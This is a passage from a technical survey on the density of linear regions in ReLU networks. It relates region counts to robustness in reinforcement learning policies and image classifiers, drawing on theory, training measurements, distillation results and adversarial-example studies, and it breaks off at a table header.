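The same theorem yields a bound on how far a typical input is from a region boundary. Imagine thickening every boundary into a slab that reaches a distance ε on either side. The slabs together fill a volume of at most about 2ε times the total boundary area, and that area is proportional to N. If ε is a small enough constant divided by N, the slabs leave much of the space uncovered, and every point in the uncovered part is more than ε from any boundary. For an input drawn evenly from K, Hanin and Rolnick obtain

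expected distance ≥ c · volume(K) / (C_bias · C_grad · N)

for some positive constant c. This is a statement about averages. Within one small network, they found that the distance varied over many orders of magnitude from point to point.

They tested the predictions on classifiers of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions began very close to N, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, staying close to N throughout. The average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. In the later paper they tried to increase the number of regions by replacing some of the labels with random ones, which the network had to memorise. This raised the number only slightly.

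These experiments matter because the theorem predicts little about training. Its formula still applies to trained networks if we treat their weights as random draws, but C_grad and C_bias may grow, and Hanin and Rolnick say there is no prior reason to expect them to stay bounded. A trained policy could therefore have ten times its initial density without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit how much individual networks differ from the average. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that the effect of depth appears in this spread of the counts.

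### When inputs lie on a surface

The theorem also treats K as a solid region of the input space, but real inputs seldom fill such a region. For example, the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot depend on one another, so the states it visits may lie close to a curved surface, called a manifold, with fewer dimensions than the state has entries.

Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. The formula keeps its shape, but only the part of each unit's gradient that points along the surface counts, just as only the slope in the direction of travel counts on a path. For a surface M with m dimensions, the expected boundary volume per unit of surface is at most

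2 · C_grad · C_bias · C_M · N

where C_M depends on the geometry of the surface. They also prove a lower bound on the average distance to the nearest boundary, measured along the surface. It is again proportional to 1/N, with a constant that depends on curvature. They leave open a lower bound on the number of regions, so the theory caps the density on a surface without guaranteeing that a network comes near the cap.

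In one experiment, they trained networks with 26 hidden units on data from a circle embedded in spaces of increasing dimension. The number of regions around the circle stayed proportional to the number of units. In another, they trained a network on portraits with random labels and compared two routes between a pair of generated faces. One route passed through 100 intermediate faces, and the other was the straight line between the two images, which consists mostly of blends that don't look like real faces. The density was significantly lower along the route through faces. A long straight line between two distant states may therefore misrepresent the density an agent encounters. Short segments between successive states should misrepresent it less.

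Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that under certain conditions an agent's states do form such a surface, at least locally. If training produces a random collection of policies and each runs from the same state for a short time δ, the states they reach concentrate around a surface with at most 2d_a + 1 dimensions, where d_a is the number of action dimensions, up to an error of order δ³. The bound on the surface's dimensions does not depend on the number of entries in the state.

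The count comes from expanding the motion in powers of time. Each action dimension pushes the state in one direction, which gives d_a directions. These pushes change as the state moves, which gives another d_a. The drift that would occur without any action adds one more. For the simulated running robot, with 17 inputs and six torques, the limit is 13, a fairly modest reduction. For the cart, with one force, the limit is 3, which is no restriction because the state has only two variables.

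Tiwari and colleagues estimated the dimension of the states recorded from four simulated robots and found it below the limit. They also built a linear system with one action and 3 to 10 state variables, in which a suitable schedule of actions can reach any state. The states that 1,000 random policies reached still had an estimated dimension of at most 3, so the restriction came from using this kind of policy rather than from the system itself.

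This supports measuring region density along trajectories instead of along random lines through the state space, most of which would pass through states the agent never reaches. However, the surface of reachable states may not be the right place to look for brittleness. A faulty sensor can report a combination of angles and speeds that the robot could never produce, and the policy will still respond to it. The regions that matter in that case lie off the surface, so a count along the trajectory misses them.

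No theorem covers the quantity Cohan and colleagues measure, either. The result on attainable states assumes deterministic motion, exact knowledge of how actions affect future reward, and an extremely wide policy with one hidden layer, simplified so that its output is linear in its weights. That policy also uses GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so it has no regions. The results on density average over random networks on a fixed path or surface, but an agent's path depends on its policy's weights, because the policy determines where the agent goes. Even for untrained policies, no one has proved that averaging over networks on one fixed path gives the same density as averaging over networks that each follow their own path.

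### Density and steepness in a single trained network

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid averaging over random networks. They take one trained network, keep its weights, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each hidden bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. The density at an input x is the expected boundary area inside a small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume, as the ball shrinks to a point. Local complexity, in their sense, is the average of this density over the data. (Humayun and colleagues use the same name for their count of units that switch within a small frame.)

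The definition gives the familiar formula again, except that the threshold's probability density now comes from the noise. Each unit contributes the length of its gradient times the probability density of the noise at the value that moves its boundary onto x. For the cart policy with σ = 0.1, the sum unit has a weighted sum of −0.1 and a gradient of length √2 at the state (0.9, 1), so it contributes about 3.4. The other two boundaries are too far away to contribute noticeably. At (0.5, 0.9), all three boundaries are far away, and the total is about 0.00002.

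Patel and Montúfar then relate local complexity to what they call total variation, the average length of the network's own gradient over the data. For a policy with one continuous action, this is its average steepness over the states. Rearranged, their bound is

total variation ≤ C / (L · c) · (local complexity + correction terms)

Here L is the number of layers and c depends on the noise. C is the largest Lipschitz constant of any later part of the network, meaning the maximum rate at which any such part's output can change with its input. One correction term comes from the noise, and the other from units that have no influence on the output. Such units were usually found to be absent in networks of reasonable width.

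Low local complexity therefore limits average steepness, provided the later layers are not too steep. A network with very high local complexity can still be almost flat, and the theorem does not imply that it is fragile. The limit also depends on C, which may change during training. Patel and Montúfar show that the relationship between local complexity and average steepness can then become complicated.

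Low total variation does not by itself guarantee robustness, because total variation is an average and a single steep spot can cause a failure. For networks with one input, however, the paper shows that a low enough total variation does guarantee it. Suppose a classifier chooses a class when its output is positive, the output at x is above γ, and the data have a density of at least p within a distance ε of x. To change the class within that distance, the output would have to fall by more than γ, which would add more than pγ to the total variation. The class therefore cannot change within that distance if the total variation is at most pγ. This argument fails with more inputs, because a steep, narrow dip can occupy so little volume that it barely affects the average.

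### How far a decision is from changing

For discrete actions, the lemma by Croce and colleagues gives the most direct link between regions and robustness. It compares the distance to the nearest region boundary, d_B, with the distance to the nearest tie between actions if the current affine rule held everywhere, d_D:

d_B = the smallest value, over all hidden units, of |weighted sum| / ‖gradient of that sum‖

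d_D = the smallest value, over all other actions, of (lead of the preferred action's score) / ‖gradient of that lead‖

When d_D ≤ d_B, d_D is exactly the size of the smallest disturbance that can change the action, because the nearest tie lies within the region, where the rule holds, and any tie outside the region is at least d_B away. Otherwise, d_B is only a lower bound on the size of the smallest such disturbance.

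In the cart example with two actions, "right" leads by 0.05 at (0.5, 0.9), and the gradient of the lead has length 1.12. Dividing the lead by this length gives 0.045, the exact distance found earlier. At (0.9, 1), "left" leads by 0.4 and d_D is 0.36, slightly more than the true distance of 0.33, because the nearest tie lies across a region boundary, where a different rule holds.

The lemma also works for other ways of measuring a disturbance. If the errors in position and velocity can each be as large as e, we divide by the sum of the absolute slopes instead. At (0.5, 0.9) the result is 0.05/1.5, or about 0.033, so errors of that size in both readings are enough to change the action.

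A tiny disturbance flips the action at the state (0.5, 0.9), which has almost no local complexity. At (0.9, 1), where the local complexity is 3.4, the disturbance must be about seven times larger. Packing more boundaries around a state shrinks d_B, and with it the radius we can guarantee with so little computation, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the true distance to a different action.

### Testing the inference on the cart policy

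The mathematics alone does not imply that a policy with high region density is brittle. Three small changes to the cart policy illustrate this. The baseline is the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), with 2 transitions, 3 units and a density of 2/9.

The first change multiplies the output weights by ten. Like the earlier hundredfold change, it makes the policy steeper and leaves every region in place, so the density is still 2/9. Local complexity does not change either, because it depends on the hidden units. Patel and Montúfar's bound still holds because C, the steepness of the later layers, also grows tenfold.

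With the original weights restored, adding a fourth hidden unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), with an output weight of zero leaves every action unchanged. The segment crosses a new boundary at x = 0.5, so it has 3 transitions with 4 units, and the density rises to 3/(4 × 3) = 1/4. The slope does not change at this boundary, so it separates two activation regions but not two linear regions, and the theorems exclude special cases such as a weight of exactly zero. A small nonzero output weight, such as the 0.001 used earlier, avoids both problems. The slope then changes at the boundary, and the density is still 1/4.

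In the version with two actions, the agent switches direction at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 on this segment. Raising the output bias in the score for "right" from 1 to 1.4 moves the switches to x = 0.9 and x = 1.1. Raising it to 1.6 removes them, and the agent pushes right along the whole segment. Neither change moves a region boundary, so the density stays at 2/9. With a bias of 1.4, however, the distance from x = 0.55 to the nearest switch along the segment grows from 0.05 to 0.35.

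One way density and brittleness could rise together is through the steepness of the hidden units, which appears in the formula for density and also affects the steepness of the policy. If we multiply the cart's first-layer weights by ten and leave the biases alone, the policy becomes ten times steeper, and the boundary at x + v = 2 moves to x + v = 0.2. On the short segment from (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1), the number of transitions rises from 1 to 2, and the density doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. On the original long segment, the density stays at 2/9 because the extra crowding is all near the origin. Whether density tracks steepness in a trained policy may therefore depend on where training adds the steepness. Adding it in the hidden layers can pull boundaries closer together, but adding it in the output layer doesn't change the number of transitions.

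## Measurements of reinforcement learning policies during training

Theory gives an expected region density for an untrained policy but provides little information about how training changes it. Cohan and colleagues measured this change in what they believe was the first detailed study of how the regions of ReLU policies develop. They trained policies to control four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Walker, an upright two-legged robot; Ant, which has four legs; and Swimmer, a chain of links that swims through a fluid. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting trajectories and making small, limited changes to the policy.

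The study used 18 network architectures with between 32 and 192 hidden units, and arranged each total in several ways to separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. For example, 64 units could form one layer of 64, two layers of 32 or four layers of 16. The researchers trained every architecture five times on each task, with different random seeds and for two million time steps, which produced 90 policies per task.

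The researchers chose architectures that could all learn the tasks well, so that changes in the regions would not just reflect a failure to learn. This worked better for some robots than for others. The returns (total rewards per episode) of the policies for HalfCheetah, the paper's main example, ranged from about 3,400 to 6,700, but those of the Walker policies ranged from about 700 to 6,100. The average Walker return more than doubled between one million and two million steps, so many of these policies were probably still improving when training stopped.

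### Three paths through the same network

Training changes the policy, and the policy changes the path. To tell these effects apart, Cohan and colleagues counted region transitions along three kinds of trajectory:

- A fixed trajectory comes from the fully trained policy. The researchers swept this one path through every earlier snapshot of the network, so any change in the count comes from the network.
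- A current trajectory comes from the snapshot itself. It contains the states that the agent reached at that stage of training.
- A random-action trajectory comes from an agent that ignores the policy and acts at random. If training packed regions around the agent's own route, the density there should pull ahead of the density on random-action paths.

The fixed trajectory comes from the finished agent, and an early snapshot could not have reached most of its states. Measurements along it show whether the network's partition of the state space becomes finer where the finished agent will run, while measurements along the current trajectory show what the agent encountered as it learned.

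### Transitions rise while density falls

Along the fixed trajectory, the number of transitions rose gradually by about 50% during training, and so did the density, since the path length and the number of units stay the same. The rise looked similar in every architecture, and the densities of different architectures agreed to within about 30%. The rise was modest compared with the tenfold change the theory would have allowed. It was also not much larger than the differences between architectures, so a single density measurement would be a poor guide to how far a policy's training has progressed.

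Along current trajectories, the number of transitions started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. The density of transitions started high and fell, because the trajectories lengthened faster than the transitions accumulated.

The number of transitions can rise while their density falls, even if the network doesn't change. For the cart policy described earlier, the short segment has 1 transition and a density of 1.1, and the long one has 2 transitions and a density of 0.22. If the cart moves from short trips to long ones, the number of transitions doubles and the density falls by four fifths.

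Of the later papers that cite the study, Huchette and colleagues cite it as finding a 50% rise in transitions, while Patel and Montúfar cite it as finding a fall in density. Both summaries are correct, but they describe different paths. Huchette and colleagues also say that the number of repeated regions falls with training. That fits HalfCheetah, where repeat visits were high early on, but on the other robots repeat visits generally increased as the agents settled into a gait.

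The densities on current and fixed trajectories have to converge, because by the end of training the current policy is the final policy. Cohan and colleagues suspect that the high density at the beginning comes from unstructured early exploration and from the way they initialised the networks. Every bias starts at zero, so initially multiplying a state by a positive number does not change which units are on, and every region boundary passes through the origin. If we shrink a path towards the origin to half its size, it crosses the same boundaries over half the length, so its density doubles.

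Two other settings place the agent near the origin, where the boundaries are closest together. The training program rescales observations so that the average state is at the origin, and it scales the initial output weights by 0.01, so an untrained policy applies almost no force. A robot that hardly leaves its average posture follows a short path through this dense region. Some of the density measured early in training may therefore reflect the initial weights rather than learning.

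### Little sign of crowding along the agent's route

The density of linear regions along random-action trajectories fell slightly during training and ended only marginally lower than the density along the agent's own trajectories. Training therefore did not concentrate regions much where the agent goes. This comparison is limited because an agent acting at random also passes through many ordinary states near the start of an episode and may never reach more distant parts of the state space.

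As another check, the researchers drew 100 infinite lines, each through the origin and a random state from the final trajectory. The lines crossed about one boundary per hidden unit throughout training, which agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's results for classifiers. This check is weaker than it looks because a first-layer unit's boundary is flat, and an infinite line crosses a flat surface exactly once unless the two are parallel. Six of the 18 architectures have only one hidden layer, so they had to average one crossing per unit regardless of training. In the other 12, the first-layer units keep the average close to one, and only deeper units can change it.

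Depth had a small effect on the density of regions. Along the fixed trajectory, deeper networks had a moderately higher density than shallow ones with the same number of units. This broadly agrees with the theory, which predicts that density depends mainly on the number of units.

Cohan and colleagues also drew the regions of a HalfCheetah policy with two layers of 32 units, using two-dimensional slices through its 17-dimensional input space. Each slice passed through three states from either the final trajectory or a random-action trajectory. The regions looked about equally dense in both cases. The three states lay in areas where the regions were sparser, which surprised the researchers, though Novak and colleagues had reported the same pattern for image classifiers in 2018.

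The framing of the pictures might contribute to this. Each slice is centred on the circle through its three states. If the three states are about equally far from the origin, the centre of that circle is the point of the slice nearest to the origin. Any boundaries still clustered around the origin after training would appear in the middle of the picture, with the three states on the circle around them. A comparison with other points at the same distance from the origin would settle this, but the paper does not make one.

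### Other algorithms, tasks and networks

Cohan and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on PPO by repeating the experiments with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They trained 12 architectures with up to 256 hidden units for one million steps. The density began very high, dropped rapidly and then rose as it had under PPO. They attribute the early peak to the reward for varied actions, which fades during training, and to a different initialisation. On the fixed trajectory, the results were broadly similar for all the robots except Swimmer. Densities on fixed, current and random-action trajectories again ended in the same range.

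The four robots all move in cycles, so the researchers also tested LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Transitions and density along the fixed trajectory rose gradually, much as they did for the robots. Density along current trajectories fell for the robots but not for the lander. The lander's trajectories lengthened at first and then stopped growing once the agent had learned the task, which supports the explanation that longer trajectories cause the fall in the robots' density.

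PPO also trains a value network, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. When Cohan and colleagues varied the architecture of this network on HalfCheetah, its regions developed in much the same way as the policy's. The value network does not select actions, so the rise in density may have little to do with finer control.

The one clear exception was behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions instead of learning by trial and error. For each architecture, the researchers recorded 500 episodes from a trained HalfCheetah policy and used them to train new networks of the same shape. The clones earned similar returns, but their region density was much lower and did not rise during training. Their trajectories were also shorter and crossed far fewer boundaries.

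Cohan and colleagues offer two explanations for the clones' lower density. The first is that a reinforcement learner encounters only a small part of the state space at first, and the boundaries it forms there may persist and shape later ones. A clone trains on the full range of recorded states from the start and may divide the space more evenly. The second is that the clones started from different weights, with random biases instead of zeros. Random biases spread the boundaries out from the origin before training, which could lower the density by itself. Training clones from PPO's starting weights would separate the two explanations. Without that test, the experiment is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces a distinctive geometry.

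The researchers conclude that a trained policy's complexity comes mainly from fine-tuning, not from large growth in the complexity of the function along its trajectories. Training seems to change the affine rules and where they apply more than it changes how many the agent uses. This is a reasonable reading of the fixed-trajectory result, but counting transitions does not measure how much the rules changed.

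### What nobody seems to have measured

Cohan and colleagues never tested whether the policies were brittle, which is the most important gap for our question. They did not disturb the observations, push the robots or compare the Jacobian with the density. Their code is public and the networks are small, so someone could add such a test without much computation.

All the tasks have continuous actions, including the paper's version of LunarLander. The policies therefore have no decision boundaries, so its results cannot show whether linear regions are denser near such boundaries. The paper also reports only the mean density over each trajectory, so short bursts of transitions between regions would not be visible.

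The evidence from HalfCheetah is also narrow because its gait is repetitive. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) examines a policy trained on a newer version of this task and finds that similar postures and movements recur in a nearly fixed order. A long episode therefore consists largely of one repeated stride. Counting transitions over the whole episode gives a precise figure for that stride but covers few of the situations a robot might face after a stumble.

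The networks are small by current standards. The largest PPO policy has 192 hidden units, while the standard network has 512, in two layers of 256. There are no known replications of the trajectory counts since 2022, and no known extensions to much larger policies, image inputs, or agents that learn a long series of tasks.

The closest work on image inputs and continual learning is *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026), which studies why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. It defines an effective number of activation regions as 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the activation patterns that the data produce. Unlike a plain count, this measure gives little weight to regions that contain few of the inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over eight patterns, the effective number is 8. If half of them share one pattern and the rest are spread evenly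 over four others, H is 2 and the effective number is 4, although five patterns occur.

The exact entropy is too hard to compute for a large network, so Robine and colleagues calculated an upper bound. They used each unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which the unit is on, and subtracted an allowance for units that tend to switch together. They did this only for image classifiers that learned one task after another. Under ordinary training, the contribution from the firing rates declined steadily from task to task. Adjusting each unit's threshold so that the unit was on for about half the inputs largely prevented the decline and improved accuracy.

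They also tested Rainbow DQN, which learns Atari video games from screen images. They report its firing rates but no estimate of the number of regions. In the standard version, almost all the units were on for very few inputs. Of the four versions compared, the one with adjusted thresholds scored highest in four of six games and tied for highest in the other two.

These firing rates limit how often an activation pattern can change. If a unit is on at only k of the recorded states in an episode, it can switch at most 2k times from one recorded state to the next. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a unit that is on 1% of the time switches at most 20 times. A video-game agent whose units fire less often as it trains might well lose transitions, whereas Cohan and colleagues' robots gained them during training. A high firing rate does not guarantee many switches, since a unit that is on for half the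 episode might switch hundreds of times or only once, so someone would have to count the transitions directly.

### How many linear pieces the behaviour needs

A ReLU policy may use many more regions than its task requires. We can test this by distillation, which means training a simpler model (the student) to imitate a trained policy (the teacher). If a student made of a few affine controllers gets nearly as much reward as its teacher, the task does not require most of the teacher's regions.

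Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, place centre points in the state space and give each its own affine controller. In any state, the distilled policy uses the controller of the nearest centre. The algorithm starts with a single controller, adds another where the imitation error grows too large, and merges neighbouring controllers that have become similar.

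The experiments used two small tasks, SimpleGoal and Mountain Car. In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. The best student had 13 controllers. The students' average return was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the teacher, partly because some students fell into the pit. In Mountain Car, the best student had 32 controllers, and the students' average return was 93.5, the same as the teacher's.

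Their later method, described in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026), needs far fewer controllers. It adds them where the teacher's value estimates indicate that the student's actions are likely to lead to low reward, so a copying error that barely affects the reward is less likely to produce a new controller. The students averaged 3.6 controllers on SimpleGoal and 5.8 on Mountain Car.

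One Mountain Car student had just three controllers. Write x for the car's position and v for its velocity. In the middle of the valley, the force is

−1.85x + 39.9v − 1.57

At x = −0.5, this rule applies a force of about −0.64, to the left, when the car is at rest. When the car comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.04, the rule applies a force of about +0.95, to the right. A second controller turns the car around on the left slope, and a third applies full force to the right on the way to the top. A single affine rule can therefore handle situations that need opposite actions, so the number of manoeuvres is weak evidence of how many regions a policy needs.

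In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use a decision tree with an affine controller at each leaf. Each branching point compares a weighted sum of the state variables with a threshold, so it can divide the state space along a flat surface at any angle. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and the algorithm merges neighbouring leaves when one controller can serve both. They tested it on nine tasks, and in eight of them the teacher had two layers of 400 and 300 ReLU units.

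| Task | Nearest-centre students (2026): average number of controllers, share of teacher's return | Tree students: maximum number of controllers, share of teacher's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleGoal | 3.6, 89% | not tested |
| Mountain Car | 5.8, 97% | 8, 98% |
| Lunar Lander | 55.9, 96% | 16, 90% |
| Bipedal Walker | 116.7, 72% | not tested |
| Pendulum | not tested | 8, 92% |
| Inverted Pendulum | not tested | 4, 84% |
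| Inverted Double Pendulum | not tested | 8, 103% |
| Swimmer | not tested | 4, 90% |
| Reacher | not tested | 16, 80% |
| Hopper | not tested | 16, 89% |
| HalfCheetah | not tested | 64, 78% |

The numbers in the last column are upper limits set by the depth of the tree, and merging can reduce them. In one Mountain Car example, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues obtained two rules that performed as well as the teacher. The shares of return are only roughly comparable across tasks, because a return of zero represents a different level of performance in each.

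These numbers are small for teachers of this size. If a straight line crosses about one boundary per hidden unit, as in Cohan and colleagues' test, a line through a teacher with 700 hidden units would cross about 700 boundaries, whereas the HalfCheetah student has at most 64 controllers for the whole state space. Many of the boundaries a trained agent crosses probably separate rules that are almost the same, or whose differences barely affect the reward.

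However, the number of controllers also depends on how the centres are chosen. When Deproost and colleagues placed new centres at random, the Lunar Lander students needed 152 controllers on average instead of 56, and their return was slightly higher. Halving the minimum distance between centres on SimpleGoal changed one partition from 3 regions to 9. A student may also need fewer pieces than any ReLU network would, because its actions can jump at the border between two controllers and a ReLU policy's cannot.

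The approach worked less well on harder tasks. The Bipedal Walker students lost more than a quarter of the teacher's return, and the HalfCheetah students lost 22%. More controllers did not always help. With random placement, the Bipedal Walker students averaged 364 controllers but got a lower return than those with 117. Either these gaits depend on fine detail that the students missed, or the methods divided the space in poor places.

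Judging by the students, the need for detail also varies from place to place. In a Lunar Lander student, the controllers clustered near the ground and around the height where the descent begins. The algorithm can add controllers only where it has data, so the clusters may partly reflect where the lander spent its time. Still, they resemble the uneven pattern that Cohan and colleagues looked for at the start of their study.

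*Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (2024) proposes the HyperCombinator, a policy network built from a small number of linear pieces, and the designer controls that number. One could use it to test brittleness directly by training policies with different numbers of pieces on the same task and then disturbing them all equally.

So far, distillation provides only indirect evidence on brittleness, since these studies measured returns mainly under normal conditions. The inverted double pendulum, where an agent balances two linked poles on a cart, is suggestive because small errors in the action quickly upset the balance. A tree with at most eight affine controllers slightly outperformed its teacher on this task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tried ordinary decision trees, which output a constant action in each region. Even at a depth of 16, these earned only 5% of the teacher's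 return, so dividing the state space more finely did not make up for having no slope within each region.

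## What region density measures in image classifiers

Most experiments that relate activation regions to robustness use image classifiers, which train quickly on standard datasets. It is also easy to tell whether a perturbation has succeeded, because the predicted class changes. Cohan and colleagues did not perturb their policies, so their results do not show whether dense regions are associated with brittle behaviour.

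An agent that always picks its highest-scoring action is in effect a classifier of states, so the formulas for an image classifier's regions, slopes and distances to the decision boundary also apply to the agent's policy. But a classifier handles each image separately, whereas a policy's action affects the next state, so later actions can correct an error or make it worse. A changed action also does not always reduce the reward, whereas a wrong class is always a mistake.

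The tasks also differ in how steep a good solution should be. Tiny changes to a photograph should not change its label, so a good classifier is fairly flat around real images. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, attribute their results to this property of images and warn against extending them to tasks that may lack it, such as weather forecasting. Control tasks can lack it too, because a policy that balances a pole has to respond strongly to a slight tilt.

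Many classifier studies also measure generalisation, which is how well a network performs on images it did not train on. Networks that generalise better are not always more robust. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reviews conflicting evidence on this relationship. In one study it covers, more accurate classifiers were easier to attack, while in another, which compared eight models, the models that generalised better were also more robust.

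### Slope and transitions near training images

Novak and colleagues measured how steep a network is within a region separately from how often the region changes along a path. They measured steepness by taking the Jacobian of the class probabilities (the softmax outputs) and averaging its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, over test images. If we add independent noise with a tiny variance ε to every pixel, the squared change in the output is on average about ε times the squared norm. The norm therefore describes sensitivity to typical noise, not to the worst disturbance an attacker could find.

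To measure region transitions, they placed about a million points along a closed path and counted the units that switched between neighbouring points. Unlike the exact line sweep, this method can miss a region narrower than the gap between points.

In their first experiment, they trained a 20-layer network on handwritten digits 128 times and averaged the results along three kinds of elliptical path:

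- A random ellipse almost never comes close to a real image.
- An ellipse through three training images of different digits passes through blends of those digits in between.
- An ellipse through three training images of the same digit stays closer to realistic images, since a blend of two sevens often still looks like a seven.

Both measures stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the other two, they dropped sharply near the training images and were lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. The training images therefore sat in flatter areas with fewer boundaries than their surroundings, contrary to the guess that networks have more regions near their data.

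These networks had no biases, so their region boundaries crowd together near the origin, but this is unlikely to have distorted the result for these ellipses. Every point on an ellipse through three images is a weighted sum of the images, where the weights add up to 1 and so do their squares. Novak and colleagues scaled all images to the same length, so if the three images are also equally similar to one another, every point on the ellipse is the same distance from the origin. In that case, the drops must have another cause.

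The second experiment compared sensitivity and generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, across networks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it covered 2,160 networks of many sizes, all with perfect accuracy on the training images. On all four sets of images, networks with a larger Jacobian norm tended to have a larger gap. The number of transitions was not generally related to the gap, largely because bigger networks have more units that can switch.

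Novak and colleagues did not divide by the number of units, so this result does not rule out the density that Cohan and colleagues use. Novak and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the transition count, comparing pairs of networks with the same size and settings except for one of four differences: correct or random labels, training with or without altered copies of the images, ReLU or another activation function, and small batches or the full set of images at each training step. In all four comparisons, the Jacobian norm was lower for the option that generalised better. The transition count was also lower for that option in three of them, but not in the comparison of batch sizes. At a fixed network size, the transition count therefore gives some information about generalisation, but less than the Jacobian norm does.

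The Jacobian norm was less reliable for single images. Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones. This follows from the softmax function, because if the network gives the correct class a probability p, the slope of that probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when the network is confidently right or wrong. The norm therefore depends on both how steep the scores are and how undecided the network is, so it cannot identify confident mistakes. The Jacobian of the raw scores, which leaves out the effect of indecision, predicted test performance less well.

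### From a test image towards an adversarial one

An adversarial image is a real image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network predict a different class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) creates one in a single step by shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount e, using the local slope to choose the direction that raises the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, argued that it works because networks are too linear. If the affine rule at the original image still holds at the altered one, a score changes by e times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, which can be large when there are thousands of pixels.

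Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine, their exact line sweep, to test whether a test image and its FGSM version share an affine rule. They found that the line between the two images crossed many regions, and that the average slope along it differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250%. FGSM still fools networks, so the local slope can identify a harmful direction even though it predicts the size of the effect poorly.

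They also compared the harmful FGSM direction with random directions by counting pieces per unit of distance. For ordinary networks on one set of images, the FGSM direction was typically about a third denser (median ratio 1.36). The ratio varied a lot, though, and the FGSM direction was no denser than a random one for about a quarter of the lines, so high density is only weak evidence that a direction is harmful.

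Differences between training methods were larger. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested networks trained with DiffAI and networks trained on adversarial images found by projected gradient descent (PGD). DiffAI aims for provable robustness by passing a whole neighbourhood of each training image through the network, while PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM that takes many small steps. The same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer regions in these networks than in ordinary ones. The FGSM direction was also no denser than a random one in the DiffAI networks, with a median ratio of 0.98, compared with 1.22 in the PGD networks.

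This is some of the best evidence that low density and robustness occur together, but Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether low density contributes to robustness, robustness lowers density, or something else affects both. The steepness of the hidden units is a plausible common cause, since it affects both density and sensitivity.

### Why the same density can hide different functions

A count treats every region boundary alike, whether the slope reverses there or barely changes. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, compared density with a measure that takes the size of these changes into account. They draw a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends of a segment and measure the area between this line and the actual output:

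absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

Here f is one of the network's scores, a is the straight line, and the integral runs along the segment. When there are several classes, they combine the deviations of all the scores into one number.

On the cart policy's segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), the action starts and ends at −0.5 and dips to −1.5 in between. The dip is a triangle of width 2 and height 1, so its area, the absolute deviation, is 1. Multiplying the output weights by ten raises the deviation to 10 and leaves the region density at 2/9. Adding the fourth unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), with an output weight of 0.001 raises the density to 1/4 but changes the deviation by only about 0.001.

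Absolute deviation does not measure steepness within a region, because a segment that stays in one region has a deviation of zero however steep the network is there.

Gamba and colleagues measured both quantities along 1,024 closed paths, each joining eight slightly shifted copies of a CIFAR-10 training image. They tested two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, and made the task harder by replacing some training labels with random ones. A network that memorises random labels has to assign different classes to similar images, so its output should bend more.

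As expected, absolute deviation was higher for a network trained with random labels than for one trained with the correct labels on at least 99% of the paths. Density was higher with random labels on 78% to 100% of the paths for ResNet18, depending on the share of random labels, but on almost none for VGG8. Within any one network, the rank correlation between density and deviation across paths was weak, between −0.15 and 0.27. Gamba and colleagues conclude that density is a "fragile" measure of non-linearity.

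The researchers also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on data with 20% random labels. Test error peaked once the networks were wide enough to memorise all the labels, then fell as width increased further. Absolute deviation rose and fell in the same way, whereas density only rose. Density rose partly because wider networks have more units and the researchers did not divide by their number. The experiments with random labels that compare networks of equal size are therefore stronger evidence against density.

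Absolute deviation has a similar weakness, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the deviation by ten without changing any predicted class. A network trained until it has memorised its data may well have larger scores, which could account for some of the differences. The study also tested no adversarial images, so it links deviation to memorisation and test error but not directly to robustness.

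*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the warning that a region count can overstate how non-linear a network is. It still describes the count as highly relevant to solving optimisation problems that contain a trained network, because a large count makes them harder to solve. That difficulty reflects how much computation an analysis needs, not how the network responds to a disturbance.

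### Fewer regions can mean failed learning

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Expressivity Saturation* that harder tasks produce denser regions only up to a point, so density does not simply reflect a task's complexity. They trained a network with three layers of 32 ReLU units to memorise random labels for random points in a square. Adding more points makes the task harder, because the network has to separate conflicting labels over shorter distances. They listed every region inside the square and found about 1,150 before training.

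| Training points | Regions after 10,000 passes through the data | Regions after 50,000 passes |
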